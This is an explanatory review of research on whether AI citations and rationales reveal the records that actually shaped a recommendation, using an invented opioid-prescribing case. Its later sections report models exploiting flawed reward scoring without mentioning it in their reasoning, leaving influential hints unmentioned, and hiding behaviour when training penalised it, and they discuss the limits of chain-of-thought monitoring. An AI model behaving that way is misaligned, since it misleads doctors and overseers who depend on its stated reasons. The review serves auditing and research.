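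Wallat and colleagues devised the test and tried it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia. When the researchers copied the statement into a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the copied statement reappeared in the new answer.

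The 57% is therefore an early figure, the highest of three, for one model. Others have since quoted it more broadly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that current retrieval systems post-rationalize up to 57% of their citations. Even for Command R+, the figure measures how often the model cited a planted document, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful.

### A repetition with four smaller models

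Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. A search agent is a model that learns to issue its own queries and read the results. The training rewarded all three agents for correct final answers, and it also rewarded one of them, R-Search, for steps in its search.

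All four models received the same five passages for each question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The table gives the share of sentences whose citation moved to a previously uncited passage after planting.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
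| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia and RAGTruth uses other web text, but Khan and Bhuyan could not say why the rates for RAGTruth were so much lower. A hospital should not assume that any of these rates applies to its own records.

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more reliable. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one. The agents also could not run their own searches, so their citations might be more or less reliable in normal use.

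This result is not surprising, because the reward never depended on the citations. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a search agent for writing reasoning that reflected the text it had just retrieved. Its score on that measure was about 14% higher than that of a comparable version of Search-R1. A language model assigned the score by judging whether the reasoning was consistent with the text, so the score isn't evidence that the text caused the reasoning. The measure also didn't cover citations.

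Several differences could explain why Command R+ scored 57% on Natural Questions and the Qwen model scored 14.0%. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so a planted document could gain a citation without displacing the original. The earlier study also excluded answers in which the copied words did not reappear, but this probably explains only part of the gap. The copied words appeared in 60–74% of answers in Khan and Bhuyan's unedited runs. If the planted runs were similar, excluding answers without those words could have raised 14.0% to about 23% at most.

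### The unedited control

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked. They compared each planted run with a run on the same passages without the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them.

The second share is zero for passages the model had not cited. Removing the added words restores the original input, and because the model always chose the most probable next word, it repeated its original answer. The rates in the table are therefore due to planting.

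When the researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited the altered passage somewhere. Without the planted words, all of the answers cited it, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. Planting the words therefore lowered the citation rate by 10.4 percentage points on RAGTruth (from 623 of 623 answers to 558) and by 15.9 to 21.1 points on the other datasets. Without this control, the results would look like very frequent post-rationalization.

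Planting thus made the model slightly less likely to cite the passage at all. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, they found a positive effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

Citations also vary by chance from run to run. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions from fixed search results. When they repeated runs with identical input, 15% of decisions about whether to cite a given source changed. This change is about as large as the effect of planting on the Qwen model, so a planting test on such a system would need repeated runs.

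### What a moved citation proves

The cartoon summary had no connection with the film until the researchers altered it, and the citation then moved to that summary. This shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites. Finding a sentence's wording in the cited record is therefore weak evidence that the sentence came from that record.

The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article and cited the article for that reason, or it may have known the answer from training. In either case, the citation could have moved once the same words appeared elsewhere, so the move does not prove that the first citation was unfaithful.

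Even the second citation has another possible explanation. The altered summary did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the", and the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the summary could count as following that instruction. They did not check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

A citation that stays in place does not prove faithfulness either. A model that could already produce the answer and chose its citation by matching words might well keep citing the Ledger article, which has many matching words. The share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14.0%.

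Changing the actor's name in the article would test the first citation more directly. If the model then gave the new name, the article must have influenced its answer. If it still answered "Heath Ledger", it probably relied on its training or on another passage. Wallat and colleagues describe this kind of test but did not run it. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed whole documents instead. In their one worked example, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, a cited source only weakly influenced the answer.

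In the opioid case, an auditor might copy "no fracture on imaging" into the physiotherapist's letter and find that the system now cites the letter instead of the imaging report. This would show that the system's citations can depend on wording, but not whether the imaging report had affected the advice. The test also would not lead her to the old emergency note.

Copied notes put the same words in several records, and a system could correctly cite any of them. Selvam and Ghosh studied how a model chooses between such sources, using 113 pairs of web documents that supported the same fact. When one document was rewritten with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, the model cited it an average of 0.5 more times per answer. The effect on whether the model cited it at all was too uncertain to interpret. They caution that citations do not show which evidence a model relied on, so an auditor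 should not assume that the most-cited note was the most influential.

### What happens inside a model when it cites

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that control whether it adds a citation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document.

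They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. After each change, they measured how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The score was

(patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket in that run. A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the citation, and 0 means that they had no effect.

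Many parts of the model contributed to citation, and none controlled it alone. An important early step matched a name in the question with the same name in the document. When "Uganda" appeared in both, the internal values at that word in the question affected the later citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though one would expect them to matter more if the model cited because it had taken the answer from the document.

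Van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations while barely changing the answers. Strengthening the parts of the model that favoured citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Weakening the parts that the model needed for citing removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. However, on harder questions with several documents, strengthening the parts that favoured citation also raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, so citing and answering are not completely separate.

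This fits the planting results, in which copied words led to a citation. But the result comes from one small model and very short documents, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not show that it had answered from memory in any particular case. Documents that named Uganda without giving its capital would have tested more directly how far a matching name alone leads to a citation.

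### How often medical citations support the text

Studies of medical and legal research tools have mostly tested whether the cited text supports the claim, not whether the tool used that text to produce it. Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness so that a citation that fails to support its sentence cannot be faithful. Under that definition, the share of citations that support their claims is an upper limit on the share that are faithful.

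Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models on 222 invented clinical questions. Each model received sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and had to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Quotations fully supported 75.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 78.3% of GPT-5-mini's, the highest share of any model.

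Most of Claude's shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of a claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Much of what Claude wrote was therefore in the guidelines, but its original quotations did not show this. A language model judged the support, counting a claim as fully supported only if every detail appeared in the quotation.

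Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are a consumer product, not a clinical tool. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected these summaries for 3,611 health questions and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. In one case, a summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. How well the sources supported a summary was unrelated to its accuracy by physicians' criteria, so readers could not take good citations as a sign of good medical advice.

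Models that cite from memory can do much worse. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked the identifiers of medical articles that models cited in answers about rare diseases. Of 577 identifiers from Claude Opus 4.6, 94% belonged to real articles, but only 15.3% of the 577 were clinically relevant. Checking only that each article exists would have missed most of the irrelevant citations.

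### Legal citations and the tools that check them

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a preregistered evaluation first released in 2024. The tools have changed since then. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that such studies are few and each covers particular tools at one moment.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" the tools attribute to them. The cases exist and concern the right subject, so someone has to read them to find the error.

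Language models are not yet reliable at checking for lawyers whether a cited text supports a claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered genuine legal citations and asked fourteen model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the same topic.

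*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested models on 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, working in several steps, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer would still have to read the sources.

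In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians were more likely to defer to the model's answer when they judged that a citation supported it. The researchers did not vary citation quality, so some physicians may have judged a citation more favourably because they already agreed with the answer.

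## Can a retrieved record change the recommendation without being mentioned?

A retrieved record can change a recommendation without appearing in the rationale. Researchers have found that hints planted in exam questions can change a model's answers, and that personal details can change its decisions on loan and job applications, without its explanation mentioning them. Others have found that loaded phrases in a clinical note change a model's treatment advice, but they did not check whether the model's reasons mentioned those phrases. None of these experiments used a clinical or legal product in use, so they do not show how often this happens in practice.

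### Indirect routes from a record to the advice

In the invented opioid case, the model may have counted the "drug-seeking" remark from six years earlier against the patient and left it out of its written rationale. Records can also affect recommendations less directly.

The model receives only the records that the search ranks highest. Suppose a pain clinic reviewed the man's prescriptions a year after the emergency visit and found no sign of misuse. If the clinic's letter ranks sixth and the software passes on five extracts, the model receives the old note's accusation but not the clinic's finding. Ranking also complicates the removal test. If an auditor deletes the old note from the prompt, the other four extracts remain. But if she deletes it from the hospital's index and repeats the search, the clinic's letter moves up to fifth place. If the advice then changes, she can't tell whether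 removing the note or adding the letter caused it.

One record can change how the model interprets another. The physiotherapist's letter might mention that the man bent down easily to pick up his coat. This suggests that his pain varies, but when the model also retrieves a note that calls him drug-seeking, it looks like evidence that he is exaggerating. A rationale that cited only the letter would name a real influence on the recommendation, but a doctor who read the letter would not see why it had counted against the man.

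If staff pasted the old remark into the notes of three later visits, the search might return all four notes among its five results. The repeated remark would then look like four independent observations, and the copies would displace other records.

A system may also summarize a long file before passing it to the model that gives the advice. The summary might turn the old note into "previous concerns about opioid use", with no date or author. The rationale could then accurately cite the patient's history as a reason, but the doctor would not learn that this history was a single remark. The VA's blood pressure sheets similarly lost context by omitting where a reading came from.

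A file may also contain conflicting versions of a fact. If a nurse corrected the pain score from 6 to 8 after triage, both numbers might remain in the file. A rationale that cites "a pain score of 6" looks complete but omits the corrected score.

### Planted hints in exam questions

Much of the evidence on unmentioned influences comes from cue studies on general models, a method Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team attributed answers to authority figures or arranged a prompt's worked examples so that the answers followed a positional pattern. These cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

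In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For comparison, Young ran a second classifier, which looked for set phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

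| Text added to the question | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags give this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
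| Unauthorised access to the key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A sixth kind of hint reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. Across the five kinds in the table, Claude judged that the models had acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not have consistently higher rates.

The models were least likely to acknowledge the hint about an earlier answer, which is the hint most like an old assessment copied into a new note. The results for the professor hint depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. The phrase search accepted any trace that mentioned a professor's opinion, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer relied on it. Auditors must likewise decide whether a rationale acknowledges an old note if it mentions the note but does not give it as a reason.

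Results for a single model also vary between studies. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used cues such as a professor's opinion and found that DeepSeek-R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

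Models may also mention misleading hints more often than helpful ones. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models treat retrieved records similarly, their rationales may be especially likely to omit records that improved the advice.

### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

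With a hosted model, an auditor can usually see the displayed answer but not the raw trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) separately searched the traces and the displayed answers from the same experiment for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized".

Of 10,506 responses that followed a hint, 55.4% had a keyword in the trace but not in the answer, 32.4% had one in both, and 11.8% had one in neither. About two-thirds of the answers therefore contained no sign of the hint. The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which had a keyword in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

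This gap does not prove concealment. Many answers may have been too short to mention a hint, because the prompt included an instruction to select exactly one answer and Young describes no request for reasons. The keywords were also crude. The list for the hint about data tags included "source", which could easily appear in a trace for some other reason.

### How far does a hint resemble a retrieved record?

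A planted hint names an answer, whereas the old emergency note gives the model information to weigh. A model may comment on a leaked answer key because it comes from outside the case, but a clinic note looks like ordinary case material. Young placed each hint at the start of a short question. The old note was one of five extracts, and the remark might have been a single line on a full page.

These differences could raise or lower the acknowledgement rate. A model might be more likely to cite a clinical record, because doctors expect reasons to come from the file. But it might be less likely to mention a remark that only decided a close case.

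Cue studies show that a model can give a full set of reasons for an answer without mentioning the text that changed it. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when medical questions included wrong hints. To learn whether a patient's records can also change an answer without being mentioned, researchers have to alter the case material itself.

### Loaded phrases in a clinical note

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested wording much like "drug-seeking". Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about four invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then changed up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note to express doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. The vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

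Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the notes and chose one of four actions for each patient. For sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain, the choices ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The researchers scored the most limited action 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most comprehensive one 100.

All nine models tended towards less active treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language, although some barely changed their decisions for some conditions. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to shift decisions, and adding more shifted them further. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect. The further shift is only weak evidence about the effect of copied notes, because Huang and colleagues added different phrases instead of repeating the same one.

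Sickle cell disease, the condition most like the opioid case, showed the smallest effect on treatment. Huang and colleagues suggest that standard pain protocols may have limited the effect. Fibromyalgia showed the largest effect, perhaps because no objective test confirms the condition, so the models had less evidence to weigh against the doubts.

The experiment's thousands of runs cover only four patients. The researchers made 128 versions of every note by varying details such as name, age, gender and race. Some of the paired phrases also differ in substance. A patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" sounds more at risk than one who sometimes needs more than the prescribed amount, so a more cautious prescription might reflect that difference as well as the tone.

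Huang and colleagues recorded only the models' chosen actions and patient ratings, such as how likely each patient was to exaggerate discomfort. They did not examine any rationales, and in the main runs they turned reasoning off or down to its minimum. The study therefore shows that a loaded remark can change which action a model chooses, but not whether the remark would appear in the model's rationale.

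They also tested two remedies on the model most affected in each condition. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding helped less, apparently because it failed to recognise the stigmatising phrases. A summary written by a similar model might therefore keep the slant of the old emergency note but omit its date and author.

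### Race, sex and religion

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a short description, such as "A 45-year-old Black male", to the start of 150 MedQA questions. Six models answered each question once without a description and once with each of six descriptions. Adding a description changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

Much of this may be chance, because the models generated text partly at random and the researchers report no comparison between repeated runs of the same prompt. In Bolla and colleagues' other study of these six models, repeated runs of an unchanged MedQA question agreed 88% of the time on average. Similar variation here would account for at least 12 of the 20 percentage points. Some descriptions also contradicted the case, such as in a prompt that introduced a 45-year-old white male and continued with a 25-year-old woman who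 had double vision.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also measured how much the explanations for each question differed and had GPT-4o-mini flag stereotypes in them. It raised 3,128 flags, nearly three times the number of changed answers, and no clinician checked them. Neither measure shows whether an explanation mentioned the added description, so the study does not show how often the description influenced an answer without being mentioned. Huang and colleagues, who made their models' output as repeatable as possible, found that demographic details had far less effect than stigmatising language.

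Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, checked whether models mentioned the factors that influenced their decisions when they gave their reasons. They had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. A separate language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, the researchers' software produced paired versions of the applications, one emphasising the factor and the other removing or reducing it.

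Random changes in the decisions should go both ways about equally, so the researchers looked for an imbalance. Suppose that adding a sentence to 2,500 applications turns 150 rejections into approvals and 60 approvals into rejections. The net effect is

(150 − 60) ÷ 2,500 = 3.6 percentage points.

A statistical test then gave the probability of such an uneven split if the sentence had no effect. For the pairs where the decision changed, another model checked whether the stated reasons cited the factor. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as an unverbalised bias only if at most 30% of those responses cited it.

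Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because it considered the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem, and approved the other because it judged that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. A single pair could differ by chance, but across 2,500 applications Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

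The debt ratio in the loan case was true and relevant, like the pain score in the opioid case, but the sentence about religion may have affected how heavily it counted. Most of the unverbalised effects in the study were small, between about 2 and 6 percentage points. To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour particular factors, and the method detected 85% of them. But the method can only find factors that the first model proposes, and a particular applicant cannot learn from an average effect whether a factor changed her result.

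### Arguments put to a model acting as judge

Legal decision-support systems may receive arguments as well as facts, and a good judge should respond to a better argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a model's verdict depends on the advocate in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model configurations acted as judges.

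The researchers randomly assigned advocates to the two sides, so each advocate would have won about half its cases if the quality of argument made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

This influence may be legitimate, but the order in which the parties appear is not a legal reason. Reversing it changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts. The 11% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and may be due to chance. When that model decided cases without arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time in one of its two settings. Two identical runs of a model that consistent would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 18% of verdicts that changed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual verdict 97% of the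 time.

Retrieved records also reach a model in some order, often by search rank. A rationale is unlikely to mention a record's position, even if that position affected the answer.

An earlier answer in the input can also affect the recommendation. Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against one of its earlier verdicts. The model changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the prompt contained only the argument, and in 55% when the prompt also contained its earlier response. A system that retrieves its own past recommendations from a case file might show a similar effect, although this experiment presented the earlier response as part of a conversation.

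Suttle and Lillis based their results only on which party each model named as the winner, not on the model's reasoning. They noticed that the named party occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it, but they did not count how often this happened.

### Which copy did the agent read?

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied competing copies of a result by having AI agents run a geochemistry simulator and answer multiple-choice questions about its results. The simulator wrote an official report, and agents could also request a second file with the same values to more decimal places.

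When the software saved the report as a file instead of pasting it into the prompt, three GPT models did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs, usually relying on the second file. In one run, the report gave the pH as 2.751 and the second file gave it as 2.75065. GPT-5.1 opened only the second file, truncated the number to 2.750 and chose the wrong option. GPT-5.2 made this kind of mistake in 26 of the 35 runs where truncating the number instead of rounding it led to a wrong option.

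The researchers found the cause by checking which files the agents had opened. They then told the agents to answer from the report. The three GPT models opened it in almost every run and answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the correct value.

Zhang and colleagues studied the agents' answers and the files they read, but did not test whether the agents disclosed their source. Both of their files held the correct value, whereas copies in a medical record may conflict. For example, a hospital's agent might open the triage form with the pain score of 6 and never open the corrected chart. Its rationale would match the form, so a doctor who checked the citation would find nothing wrong.

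### Testing disclosure of retrieved records

The study of clinical notes did not examine the models' reasons, and the study of loan decisions did not involve retrieval. Sarfati and colleagues came closer to answering this question by removing retrieved articles and checking whether the reasoning traces changed, but their model was forecasting news events. None of these studies measured how often products in clinical or legal use let a retrieved record change a recommendation without mentioning it.

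A useful measurement would have to track individual records. The rationale in the opioid case omits the note that reversed the advice, but it would probably still pass a general check like the one in *Beyond Correctness* because it discusses the imaging report.

### When may a rationale leave a record out?

A rationale has to leave some records out, because a patient's file may contain hundreds and a doctor would learn little from a list of every extract the model received. Omitting the list of medicines from the rationale does no harm if the model would have given the same advice without receiving that list.

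A material omission is a record that the rationale does not name and whose removal would change the recommendation. Arcuschin and colleagues combine the same two conditions, influence and absence from the stated reasons, but apply them to a factor across many cases. For one record in one case, a reviewer can measure the influence as

effect of the record = share of runs giving the logged recommendation with it − share giving that recommendation without it.

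If the system advises against the opioid in ten of ten runs with the old note and in one of ten without it, the effect is 0.9. The reviewer should decide beforehand how large an effect must be to count, and which differences in the advice matter, such as a switch from an opioid to paracetamol but not a small change in wording.

She also has to decide what counts as mentioning a record. "The patient's history" is too vague, because the doctor could not tell which record to open. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as mentioned even if the model dismisses it. By that rule, a rationale that called the old note irrelevant would still mention it. If the note had reversed the advice, that description would be false, but the doctor could still find the note and an auditor could test the claim.

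The definition covers good reasons as well as bad ones. If a kidney test ruled out a drug and the rationale did not mention it, the omission would be material even if the advice was right. The doctor needs to know about the test so that she can check it is recent, and about the old remark so that she can disregard it. In the tenant's case, a lawyer who knew about the old judgment could find out whether a higher court had overturned it.

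A strict reading of the definition would also include records used in routine checks. For example, a system might advise asking about allergies before prescribing anything if it had no record that the patient has none. Naming every such record would make a rationale tedious to read. A general statement that the system always checks allergies and kidney function could cover these records, because doctors expect those checks, but it could not cover a remark about the patient's character made six years ago.

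The pain clinic's letter falls outside the definition because the model never received it. The rationale could not have mentioned the letter, and no removal test would show that it was missing. To find out whether it would have changed the recommendation, someone would have to add it to the input and run the system again.

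## Why do rationales leave out what mattered, and when are they more informative?

A rationale may leave out a factor that influenced the recommendation because the model settled on its answer before writing its reasons, or because its training rewarded good answers and not disclosure. Some influences may never be expressed in words inside the model. The text a doctor reads may also be a summary, or follow a professional format that has no place for the factor. Researchers have the most evidence about models settling on an answer first and the least about professional formats.

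### The answer may settle before the reasoning ends

A model that has already settled on an answer does not need to write about whatever led to it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when this happens by cutting reasoning traces short. They stopped each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and forced the model to answer each time. The point where the answer settled was the sentence i with the largest value of

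confidence after sentence i − confidence after sentence i − 1.

When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b worked on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so one sentence usually decided the answer. The model often questioned or rechecked that answer afterwards, but this had little effect on the answer it gave when stopped.

They also altered numbers in the traces for a harder set of problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the answer settled, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share afterwards. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The later text clearly mattered less, but changing half its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. When they altered the early part, they also removed everything after it, which may have widened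 the gap.

How early an answer settles depends on the model, the task and the measure. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used problems with several valid solutions. It cut the model's reasoning off at different points and let the model finish from each one, instead of forcing an answer there. It counted an answer as settled when 90% of the continuations ended with it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used arithmetic and counted an answer as settled only if the model never gave a wrong one after that point.

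| Study | Model | Share of the trace written when the answer settled |
|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 (26B version) | 13–23% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 43–68% |
| *Many Solutions, One Answer* | gpt-oss-20b | 80% |
| *Many Solutions, One Answer* | Qwen3-1.7B | 40–70% |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | Several training stages | Near the end |

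The two results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that a model may give its final answer when forced to answer early, yet still be able to change that answer if it continues reasoning.

Rationales may also be more informative on harder questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read two large models' final answers from their internal values well before the answers appeared in the traces, especially on easy recall questions. They saw more genuine reasoning on hard science questions. This fits the finding that named concepts mattered more on hard medical questions, although Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty.

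An early answer makes an omission possible but does not prove one, since the rationale can still mention the record that settled the answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small model simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even. They found that the model's preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer became readable. They likewise caution that this does not show that the text in between is unfaithful or has no effect.

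*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) offers preliminary evidence of a worse pattern in one open-weight model. With no planted hint, the model often reasoned soundly from the premises but gave an answer that was fixed beforehand and did not follow from the reasoning. An auditor could spot this failure by checking whether the answer follows from the stated reasons. That check would not reveal the problem in the opioid case, because the pain score and the imaging do support the advice.

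### Training rewards the answer

Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. A correct diagnosis then gets the same reward whether or not the model's reasoning trace mentions every record that affected the diagnosis.

According to a summary of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen and colleagues, such training made traces slightly more faithful at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The models learned to exploit the flaws, but in most cases this almost never appeared in their traces. Rewarding search agents for correct answers likewise did not improve their citations.

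Penalising models for giving bad reasons could make their rationales less informative. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites research in which training against unwanted behaviour in a model's written reasoning removed mentions of the behaviour but not the behaviour itself. If a developer penalised every rationale that cited a stigmatising remark, the model might learn to leave the remark out and still act on it.

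### Influences that never become words

The phrase "drug-seeking" can affect a model's advice even if the model never writes a sentence about it. The phrase can slightly raise the probability of cautious wording at many points in the trace, and each sentence may still look like ordinary clinical reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore objects to studies that treat every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, because they assume that a model's internal computation can be written out step by step. This is a good argument against accusing a model of hiding something. It is less useful to an auditor, who needs to know about the old note regardless of whether the model concealed it or could not express it in words.

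### Summaries and professional formats

Some omissions happen after the model has finished reasoning, when a provider's summary or the displayed answer leaves out something that was in the raw trace. The format of the document may also determine which reasons appear. A discharge letter normally covers the diagnosis, the main findings, the treatment and the follow-up, so a model asked to write one will probably mention the pain score, the imaging and the paracetamol. An old remark about the patient's character has no obvious place in the letter, and a doctor might leave it out too.

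The evidence for this is indirect. The VA's automated letters repeated the same omissions because they followed a fixed template, but fixed rules, not a language model, produced them. A researcher could test the effect directly by asking a model for the same recommendation in two formats, a discharge letter and a free-form account of every record that counted for or against the patient.

### When the model needs its written steps

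The hints in most cue studies were very easy to use. A model that reads "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" can choose A without writing anything about the professor. An objection posted with *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* is that such results provide little evidence about influences that a model can act on only after long reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a reasoning trace might be informative. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its steps, or it may tend to write them out even when it doesn't need to. The first reason gives stronger assurance, since a tendency may change with training.

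Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the argument from need in 2025. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), they thought earlier failures had occurred where the model could answer without a trace, so the trace could merely rationalise the answer. In tasks that required written steps, they found that a monitor reading the trace performed perfectly or almost perfectly.

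METR tested the same idea with 131 clues of varying difficulty. It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave the model a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One clue was an email exchange about a donkey that eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight. The model had to work out that the pasta was originally 11 inches long and then add 4, as the email instructed, to get 15.

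To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR asked the models to solve each clue immediately, without a reasoning trace. METR counted a clue as needing a trace if the model answered correctly no more than 1% of the time. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor said it was using a clue, and those three may have been labelling errors.

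METR also had a separate model, which had not seen the clues, judge from the trace whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did about as well on clues simple enough for the first model to use without a trace. A trace can therefore reveal an influence without mentioning it, perhaps because a correct answer to a hard problem looks odd when the working doesn't lead to it.

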